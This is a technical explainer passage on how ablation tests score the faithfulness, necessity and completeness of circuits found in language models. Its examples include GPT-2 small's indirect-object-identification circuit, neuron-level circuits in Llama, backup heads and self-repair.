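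Wang and colleagues found two heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. These "negative name-mover" heads attend to names as the ordinary name-movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model to hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. The heads contribute to the model's output, so a circuit without them describes the model less well even if it scores higher. The intact model scores 1, so a circuit that scores 1.2 is as far from it as one that scores 0.8.

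The way a researcher selects components can produce this result. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute size of their effect, which keeps edges that work against the answer. They noted that ranking by signed effect would give better-performing circuits but discard these suppressing components. On a task that involved naming a category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", one search method found a circuit of 2,000 edges that matched the full model. Circuits based on directly measured effects never scored as high. They warned that the high-scoring circuit might have missed important heads that oppose the answer.

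Scores above 1 are especially awkward when combining results across circuit sizes. The benchmark *MIB* plots faithfulness against circuit size and compares search methods by the area under the curve. *Slaying the Hydra* describes two such measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a score of 1.2 at one size can offset a score of 0.8 at another. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so both scores count as errors.

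Another solution is to cap the scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) limits them to the range from 0 to 1 so that the area does not overstate a circuit's quality, and *Slaying the Hydra* caps them at 1. Capping stops a search method from being rewarded for dropping suppressing heads. But it also gives a circuit that overshoots the same score as one that matches the model exactly, so the uncapped scores are still worth reporting.

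### The IOI result

Wang and colleagues set the pattern for these tests when they ablated everything outside their 26-head IOI circuit with means over the three-name prompts. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 (13%) below the intact model's 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A logit difference of 3.10 makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with about 35 times in the intact model.

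The 87% is a share recovered, without correction for what the model does when everything is ablated. The correction should be small for this test. With every head ablated, nothing carries the names to the last position, so the output there cannot depend on which name is correct. Because the team assigned the names at random, the logit difference should average roughly zero.

The figures above are from the preprint, which lists 26 heads in seven classes. The abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published at ICLR 2023 gives 28 heads, also in seven classes. Anyone who repeats the test therefore needs to state which list of heads and which settings they used, since other settings can give other percentages.

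A small gap is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the negative name-movers or the backup heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so by this measure it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did. The simpler circuit leaves out some heads that push the logit difference down and others that can push it up, so the effects of omitting them may largely cancel. The team preferred the full circuit because it did better on some of their completeness tests.

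The test also ablated only attention heads outside the circuit, leaving all the MLPs running. The MLPs hold about 57 million of the 85 million weights in GPT-2 small's layers, or two thirds. They recompute their outputs during the test, so they can process whatever the circuit's heads pass to them. The team found that the model could still perform the task without any single MLP except the first, but not without all the later ones at once. The 87% therefore shows only that the 26 heads are enough when all 12 MLPs are running.

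### Testing neurons instead of heads

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) applies the same test to much smaller units. It looks for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 at each token position. Like the IOI paper, this paper counts the same unit at two positions as two nodes.

The task is subject–verb agreement. Each prompt is the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the metric is the logit of the verb form that agrees with the subject ("have") minus that of the form that does not ("has"). The sentences follow four templates. For each template, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of prompts, with a singular subject in one prompt and a plural subject in the other, then tested it on 40 other pairs. They replaced every neuron outside the circuit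 with its mean over a dataset and used the normalised score.

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from gradients and kept the neurons with the highest estimates. They compared two estimation methods, integrated gradients and RelP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a neuron's value on the altered prompt and its value on the original one. RelP replaces the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. The approximations affect only which neurons enter the circuit, because the researchers ran the final tests on the original model.

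With RelP, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports near-perfect faithfulness from about 200 neurons. The result depended on which part of the MLP the researchers used as nodes. They used each neuron's activation just after the non-linear function, whereas earlier work had used the MLP's output, after a further matrix has mixed the neurons together. With integrated gradients, the circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than the circuits of MLP outputs. The researchers suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors storing distinct pieces of information in distinct neurons. They repeated the tests in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and report that the results support the same conclusions.

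The 200-neuron result needs the opposite qualification from the IOI result, because only MLP neurons are nodes in this graph. The attention heads keep running and can still carry the number of the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. The normalised score subtracts what the heads achieve when every neuron is set to its mean, but it cannot subtract what they do in combination with the circuit. The test therefore shows that 200 neurons are enough when all of the model's attention heads are intact. The 40 test pairs come from the same templates as the 300 training pairs, so the test does not show whether the same neurons would be enough for agreement in ordinary text.

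The edge test needed far more edges than the node test needed neurons, and it reached a lower score. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections between them. Their best method reached just over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which they report as 10% of the candidates. A circuit defined only by its neurons keeps every connection among them, so the node test did not require the researchers to identify which connections mattered.

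For a second task, the paper traces how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and groups 23 of the neurons involved into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The researchers then applied a different intervention, called steering, to each cluster by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", which shows that the other five influence the answer. It doesn't test whether the clusters are sufficient, because the rest of the model was still responding to the prompt.

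### What counts as "outside"

Some studies ablate even less of the complement to test a claim about one stage of a computation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita asked whether Llama models use the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. They trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the residual stream at each layer. In Llama-3-8B, its accuracy at the last token first passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats, so they looked for arithmetic neurons only from layer 16 onwards. Their ablations left all the attention heads and every MLP before layer 16 running.

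The studies described so far therefore ablate quite different things:

| Study | Ablated if outside the circuit | Always left running |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads | MLPs, normalisation layers, embeddings |
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges from the embeddings, heads and MLPs | Normalisation layers, output matrix |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | MLP neurons | Attention heads, normalisation layers, embeddings |
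| Naganna and colleagues | MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards | Attention heads, earlier MLPs, normalisation layers, embeddings |

Hanna and colleagues' test is the strictest of these about connections, because the circuit must include even the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP in order to use it. They describe that edge as essential for high faithfulness. In the other three studies, the circuit can use such connections without having to include them.

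Restricting the complement makes sense for the arithmetic question, because if the heads bring the two numbers to the last token and the late MLPs combine them, studying the second step requires leaving the first one working. Naganna and colleagues defined their circuit as the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. They scored it on 100 problems for each operation and format, and computed the means from separate problems. Since the prompts differ in length, they aligned them from the last token backwards before averaging. For addition and subtraction, the circuit came close to the full model's score with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, the score rose more slowly as they added neurons. The paper describes the neurons as sufficient "within the late-layer MLPs", which is the strongest claim this test supports, but its conclusion drops the qualification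 and calls them sufficient for correct computation.

Two features of the score make these results harder to interpret. Naganna and colleagues divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. Adding a constant to every logit changes this ratio, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 18 and the top token has 20, the ratio is 0.90, but adding 20 to every logit raises it to 0.95. The ratio also reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the right answer has the highest logit, provided that logit is positive. The researchers kept only problems that the model answers correctly, so the intact model already scores 1, and a circuit that favors the right answer more strongly than the intact model does would get the same score as one that matches it.

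The second feature is a mismatch in the normalisation. Naganna and colleagues ablated all the attention heads and MLP neurons to score the fully ablated model, but only the late MLP neurons outside the circuit to score the circuit. An empty circuit would therefore still have every head and every early layer intact, so it could score well above zero.

As an invented example, suppose the ratio is 1.0 for the intact model, 0.2 with everything ablated, 0.6 with only the late neurons ablated, and 0.95 for the circuit. The published formula gives the circuit (0.95 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 0.94, and gives an empty circuit 0.50. If we use 0.6 as the baseline instead, the circuit scores 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.875, and the empty circuit scores 0. The second score measures only what the circuit's neurons add to the components that the test never ablates.

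## How the settings of the test change the score

A faithfulness score depends on more than the baseline and the components left running. Miller and colleagues identify six settings that together specify an ablation test, and no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same combination. They also re-tested three published circuits under different settings. The table lists the six settings and the choices Wang and colleagues made when they scored the IOI circuit at 87%.

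| Setting | Options | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or smaller features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or those in the circuit's definition | Those in the definition |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a normal run, or restore it to a run on an altered prompt | Remove |
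| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

Granularity is the size of the units in the graph. Miller and colleagues used heads and MLPs as units, but they split each head's input into queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. A circuit can then include one head's influence on where another head attends without including its influence on what that head copies.

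Direction and set combine to give four experiments:

| Prompt | Activations the researcher overwrites | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit's, with ablated values | The behaviour fails |
| Original | The complement's, with ablated values | The behaviour survives |
| Altered | The circuit's, with values from the original prompt | The behaviour returns |
| Altered | The complement's, with values from the original prompt | The behaviour stays absent |

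Restoring the circuit is a less demanding test of sufficiency than ablating its complement. When researchers insert the circuit's original activations into a run on an altered prompt, nodes outside the circuit can use those activations and pass on the results, which may supply a step that the circuit lacks. When researchers ablate the complement instead, the outside nodes output only replacement values.

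### Ablating nodes or edges

When a researcher ablates a node, every later node receives the replacement. In edge ablation, as in Hanna and colleagues' formula, each node receives current outputs through the circuit's edges and stored replacements through all other edges, so two later nodes can receive different versions of the same earlier output. The explainer *How To Do Patching Fast* points out that replacing every edge that leaves a node is equivalent to replacing the node.

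A three-node example shows how the two methods can give different results. Suppose node A outputs a signal s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Node B copies it, and node C outputs B's value plus half of A's, which equals 1.5s. The proposed circuit is the chain A → B → C.

All three nodes are in the circuit, so a node test ablates nothing and the score is 100%. But the proposed circuit omits the direct connection from A to C, which the model uses. In an edge test, the researcher replaces what C receives through that connection with A's mean, which is 0. The output falls from 1.5s to s, so the score is 67%. If C subtracted half of A's value instead of adding it, the intact output would be 0.5s and the edge test would give a score of 200%.

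The IOI circuit resembles the case with subtraction. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left some connections outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions in its definition, the median score rose to well over 100%. They consider this combination the best match for the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. The proposed edges alone therefore produce a stronger preference for the right name than GPT-2 small does, and the extra connections in the node test must have reduced that preference on balance.

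*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a difference in the opposite direction for 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its task, the model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A node test can make a list of edges look better or worse than it is, so a researcher who makes a claim about particular edges has to ablate edges.

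### Replacement values, positions and prompts

Miller and colleagues also compared mean-ablation over 100 three-name prompts with resample ablation, which takes each replacement from a single three-name prompt. Resampling gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes (p = 1e-5 on a t-test) but not when they ablated edges.

The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the mean. This is probably the same effect, because a mean over one prompt is a resample ablation. Averaging over n independent prompts reduces the random variation in the replacement value by a factor of √n. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, so their means should retain about 1/√7, or 38%, of the variation between single prompts. The remaining variation can push the model towards particular names unrelated to the test prompt. A larger sample gives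 a better estimate of the same mean, so there is little reason to keep it small.

The choice of token positions had a less consistent effect. Ablating at every position, instead of following the positions in the circuit's definition, lowered the scores for IOI but raised them for the docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation in a four-layer attention-only model. Miller and colleagues conclude that the docstring circuit does significant computation at positions that its definition leaves out.

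The order of the names also affected the score. In the example with Mary and John, the names follow the pattern ABBA, where the last A is the answer. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. The IOI circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts, so its average depends on the proportion of each kind in the test.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. Wu et al. searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts and found that prompts from different templates tend to activate different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore fit some templates much better than others.

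The replacement value had its largest effect on a circuit for sports facts in Pythia 2.8B. The model reads "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", and has to answer "football". The researchers counted only football, basketball and baseball as possible answers. When they replaced every activation with its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing, but when they resampled every activation instead, it was never right. The circuit's score also fell to 0% under resampling.

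The zero arises because the altered prompts always named a player of a different sport. Resampling therefore removed the evidence for football and added evidence for another answer. The three-name prompts for IOI don't have this bias, because their names are independent of those in the test prompt. Miller and colleagues add that the result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to identify a complete circuit.

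Mean-ablation is sometimes harsher than resampling. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, uses resampling as its standard method. Under mean-ablation, its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. This may be because an altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so a resampled activation can retain details of the prompt that a mean over many prompts would erase. The paper also reports that circuits that withstood other replacement rules generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that the choice of rule matters more as the researcher ablates more edges.

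### Averages and individual prompts

The order of averaging and division, which varies between studies, affects the IOI score too. A test with two prompts shows what each order measures:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. If m_i is the full model's logit difference on prompt i and r_i is the share that the circuit recovers, the two scores are

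ratio of means = Σ m_i r_i / Σ m_i

mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ r_i

The ratio of means is also an average of the r_i, but it weights each prompt by how strongly the full model prefers the right answer, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The mean of ratios is higher when the circuit recovers a larger share on prompts where the model's preference is weak. Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit with the ratio of means. Miller and colleagues used the mean of ratios and got substantially higher percentages for the same circuit. By the algebra above, the circuit must overshoot mostly on prompts where GPT-2 small has a weak preference. You can't tell from either score that the circuit in the example missed the model's logit difference by 1 on one prompt and by 0.5 on the other.

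The IOI scores varied widely between prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to about 50 percentage points wide, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance, because otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average.

Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. Their score divides the circuit's error by the full model's effect, which is the change in the full model's output between the original and altered prompts. When that effect is close to zero, a small error becomes a very large percentage. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 27% of the full model's effect, while a larger circuit was off by about 80 times the effect. The scores fluctuated in this way even when the researchers searched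 for a circuit on each prompt separately, so averaging over unlike prompts could not be the main cause. The worst scores usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was small, and the error before division tended to be smaller on these prompts.

Near-zero denominators explain the extreme outliers well, but they explain the interquartile range less convincingly, because it ignores outliers. The intact GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI and prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts, so near-zero denominators are probably uncommon. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used a score without a denominator, the KL divergence between circuit and model, and searched for the prompts on which it was greatest. Under resample ablation, the IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from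 the original tasks. At least some of the failures on individual prompts are therefore real, though a search for the worst cases doesn't measure how common they are.

### A model whose circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which settings give the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program instead of learned in training. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

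The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head. It carries information about both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

Suppose an edge carries positional information to an attention head. If a researcher replaces the edge's activation with zero, the head loses this information and the model fails, so the researcher includes the edge in the circuit. If the researcher resamples the activation from another input, the characters change but the positional information stays the same. The output doesn't change, so the researcher leaves the edge out. Using a separate mean for each position would give the same result as resampling. A single mean over all positions would not, because it would remove the differences between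 positions.

The choice of replacement value had already affected a comparison of search methods. Conmy and colleagues had tested their search algorithm, ACDC, and two others on X-Proportion and a second Tracr model. They took the edges required under zero-ablation as the true circuit, but the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead took the edges required under resampling as the true circuit, and all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. They had also corrected a second mismatch by changing two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. For the edge from the input to the head, however, the program itself shows that the replacement value determines whether the edge is required.

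### Whether the question determines the ablation

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a single best circuit, because the ablation method partly defines the task. For X-Proportion, researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues think some settings should follow from the circuit's definition, so a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and a circuit with token positions should be tested at those positions. For the other settings, they say there is often no clearly correct choice.

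In the comments on a forum post about the paper, one reader replied that a sufficiently clear question does have a correct ablation. For example, zero-ablation is right for someone who wants to know how to reproduce the behaviour from scratch. One of the authors agreed and said that this was what they had meant. The remaining disagreement was about whether mean-ablation answers a question of its own. Let f(x, y) be the output for prompt x when the ablated components take their values from prompt y. The usual methods then compute different things:

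- resample ablation: f(x, y) for a single y
- mean-ablation: f(x, E[y]), where E[y] stands for the average replacement values
- the average over all resampled runs: E[f(x, y)]

The reader regarded resampling and mean-ablation as low-compute approximations to the average over all resampled runs. Mean-ablation gives exactly that average if everything downstream is linear. The author defended the mean, arguing that resampling from a single prompt biases the model towards that prompt's answer. Averaging many resampled runs would remove that bias, but it would not fix the problem with the sports test, because every altered prompt there supports a wrong answer.

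A clear question about the mechanism arguably determines which replacement value and reference distribution to use, since both affect what information the circuit gets without computing it. The researcher has to choose the number of prompts to average and the mixture of templates separately. Those choices affect how precise the score is and which prompts it represents, so the researcher has to report them as well.

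### What to report

The re-tests suggest that a report of an ablation test should state:

- the units in the graph, the components that always keep running, and whether the test ablates nodes or edges
- whether the test follows the token positions in the circuit's definition
- the replacement value, the reference distribution, and the number of prompts behind each mean
- the direction of the intervention and the set of components that it changes
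- the formula for the score, including its baseline and the order of averaging
- the mixture of templates, and the spread of scores across prompts as well as their average

A score also needs an estimate of its sampling error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this by drawing two random samples, with replacement, from a test set of 200 prompts and comparing the circuit's scores on them. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the 95th percentile of the differences. Any smaller difference between two circuits' scores could be due to the choice of prompts.

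Some recent work also tests the same circuit with several kinds of ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching them in two directions. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues built this kind of comparison into CircuitKIT, a software library for finding, testing and applying circuits (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). It gives one score for patching the edges outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt and another for ablating the components outside it. For the second score, the user can choose zero, a mean, or a mean for each position, and it reports each choice separately.

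Seth and colleagues ran both tests on IOI circuits, with the search methods set to discard 30% of the model's nodes:

| Model | Search method | Patching | Zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small | CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2 | EAP-IG | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On GPT-2 small, EAP-GP beats CD-T under patching but loses badly to it under zero-ablation, so a paper that reported only one test could name either method as the better one. The two tests differ in both component type and replacement value, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the replacement value alone. Mean-ablation results would help, but of the two kinds of ablation, these published comparisons report only zero-ablation, even though the library supports both.

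CircuitKIT also leaves negative scores as they are. In one test, a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct recovered 85% of the model's behaviour under patching but scored −2.61 under zero-ablation. With the rest of the model set to zero, the circuit favoured complying with harmful requests. Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 would have hidden this reversal and shown only that the circuit failed. When the full model's outputs on the original and altered prompts are nearly the same, CircuitKIT marks the score as invalid instead of dividing by a number close to zero.

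## Ablating the circuit itself

The necessity test ablates the circuit instead of its complement. It replaces the circuit's activations with their stored means and lets the complement run as usual. The prompts, means and metric stay the same.

### The necessity score

Let M∖C stand for the model with the circuit C ablated. The necessity score is

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The score is the share of the behaviour that remains, so it should be near 0. In the earlier example, the intact model had a logit difference of 4.0, and the model with everything ablated had 1.0. If ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference to 1.3, the score is (1.3 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.10.

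The score can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It is negative if the complement favours the wrong answer more than the fully ablated model does, and above 1 if the circuit was suppressing the right answer.

Adding the two scores gives a rough check on how the circuit and its complement interact. If every component added a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of the others, the sufficiency and necessity scores would add up to 1. The circuit in the example scored 0.80 and 0.10, for a sum of 0.90. The missing 0.10 is the part of the behaviour that the model produces only when the circuit and the complement are both working. A sum above 1 suggests redundancy, because the circuit and the complement can each produce some of the same behaviour alone.

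Larger circuits pass more easily. The whole model, treated as a circuit, gets a perfect score on both tests, so a necessity score means little without the circuit's size. A low score also doesn't show that the ablation spared the model's other abilities. Checking that requires a separate control.

### Why both tests are needed

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a node can combine its inputs. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. The table shows the output for two inputs, A1 and A2, as a share of the intact output. We assume that the ADDER gate's inputs contribute equally.

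| Gate | Both running | Either one ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that contains A1 but not A2. If the gate is an OR, ablating A2 changes nothing, so the circuit gets a perfect sufficiency score of 1. But ablating A1 changes nothing either, so the circuit's necessity score is also 1, which is a clear failure. Wang and colleagues' toy model, which has two identical sub-circuits, is an example. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will keep only one of them, because including the other adds nodes without raising the score.

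With an AND gate, the results are reversed. Ablating A1 destroys the behaviour, so the circuit passes the necessity test even though it lacks half of the mechanism. It fails the sufficiency test because A1 cannot produce the behaviour without A2.

Chen and colleagues combine the gates in a slightly larger example. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the model adds the two results, so its intact output is 2. The circuit {A1, A2, A3} produces the full 2 on its own, but ablating it leaves an output of 1, which comes from A4. Ablating the circuit {A1, A3, A4} brings the output to 0, but this circuit produces only 1 on its own. Only the circuit with all four inputs passes both tests.

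Their analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. When gates feed other gates, an incomplete circuit can pass both tests. For example, a model might compute (A1 AND A2) OR (A3 AND A4), which is two parallel chains of two steps each. The circuit {A1, A2, A3} gives the right output on its own because it contains the whole chain from A1 to A2. Ablating the circuit breaks both chains, so the output falls to 0. The circuit therefore scores perfectly on both tests, even though it omits A4 and includes A3, which has no function without A4.

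### Finding the redundant edges

Many search methods start from a normal run and keep an edge if removing its signal changes the output. Removing one edge of an OR gate has little effect, so a method that estimates each edge's effect separately can miss every edge of the gate. A method that removes edges one after another keeps only the last edge of the gate that it tests, so the result depends on the order. Restoring signals to a run on an altered prompt reveals each edge of an OR gate, since any one of them is enough to activate it, but can miss the edges of an AND gate.

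Chen and colleagues therefore combined both directions and tested the result on GPT-2 small, with three search methods and three tasks, including IOI. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Ablating the combined circuits lowered task accuracy and raised KL divergence from the intact model noticeably more than ablating circuits found by removal alone. The sufficiency results were about the same for both kinds of circuit, as we would expect if they differed mainly in redundant edges.

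The combined search also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For one method, Edge Pruning, at 5,000 edges on IOI, pairs found by removal alone differed on about 510 more edges than pairs found by the combined search. That fits the idea that the standard search chooses arbitrarily among redundant edges.

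Matching the gates to the head classes in the IOI circuit showed that OR gates received edges almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. The labels are approximate because they come from comparing the edges that each search kept. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some additive edges will get the wrong label.

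### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of redundancy in a real circuit comes from the IOI study. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary".

They then measured again which heads acted directly on the logits. Several heads that had contributed little before now supplied most of the preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues picked out eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name-movers. Four closely resembled ordinary name-movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The negative name-movers lowered the right answer less than before, and one now raised it.

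With a baseline near zero, a circuit of only the three name-movers would have a necessity score of about 0.95. Taken at face value, that score would mean GPT-2 small hardly depends on the heads that normally write its answer.

Unlike the second input of an OR gate, a backup head does little until the main heads are removed. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to describe. An account of how the intact model usually finds "Mary" could almost leave out the backup heads, but an account of everything that has to fail before the behaviour fails must include them. Wang and colleagues included them, which is one reason their circuit is so large, at 26 heads.

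### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the predicted token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. On most factual prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

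In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than it did in the intact model. Across 1,209 prompts, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. These experiments ablated layers by substituting values from other prompts rather than means.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a general requirement for self-repair. It may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

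Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair in individual heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted how much ablation would change the logit.

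Some of this compensation occurs without another component taking over the ablated one's function. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that lower the logit of the predicted token, and lower it less when the attention layers have raised it less. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. This small drop correctly measures the head's net effect, which was already only 0.3 before the ablation.

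Corrections like this also occur without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it doesn't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

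Normalisation also causes apparent repair. Ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes the rest 2% larger. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

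Mean-ablation does not prevent the divisor from shrinking. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was strongest, the divisor shrank 98.75% of the time under mean-ablation and every time under zero-ablation. A smaller divisor affects the logit difference less, because it enlarges a smaller number. For the same head and a logit difference of 3.56, the drop would be 0.44 instead of 0.5.

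### What "no drop" can show

These results weaken the inference from "ablating this component made no difference" to "the model doesn't use it". The component may be idle, another may have taken over its role, or removing it may have also turned off something that was cancelling its effect. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely than others to be robust to ablation.

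Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit research, because it mostly needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they should stand out even after partial repair. They add that repair may be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and that components near the threshold may be misclassified. IOI is such a set, and the 5% drop shows that repair can be nearly complete.

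A large drop is therefore better evidence than a small one, though the drop still depends on the replacement value. When the drop is small, a researcher can compare it with the component's direct effect in the intact model. A large direct effect with little total effect suggests that other components are compensating. Ablating the suspected backups together with the component tests this more directly, but it requires knowing which components to suspect.

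### Completeness

Wang and colleagues made these joint ablations part of their definition of a complete circuit. They required the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same components are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit C, the gap

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Here F(M∖K) is the average logit difference with only K ablated, and F(C∖K) is the average with K and everything outside the circuit ablated.

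Both of the main tests are special cases. If K is empty, the gap is |F(C) − F(M)|, which measures faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, the gap is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, the absolute value of the numerator of the necessity score. Other subsets can reveal omissions that neither test detects. In the example with two chains, the circuit {A1, A2, A3} passed both tests even though it omits A4. If K is {A1}, the circuit is left with A2 and A3 and outputs 0, but the model still has A3 and A4 and outputs 1.

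Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of 26 heads, so they chose subsets in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes such as all the name-movers, and ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. (The match with the 87% faithfulness result is a coincidence.) In the worst case, the circuit and the model behaved quite differently after losing the same heads.

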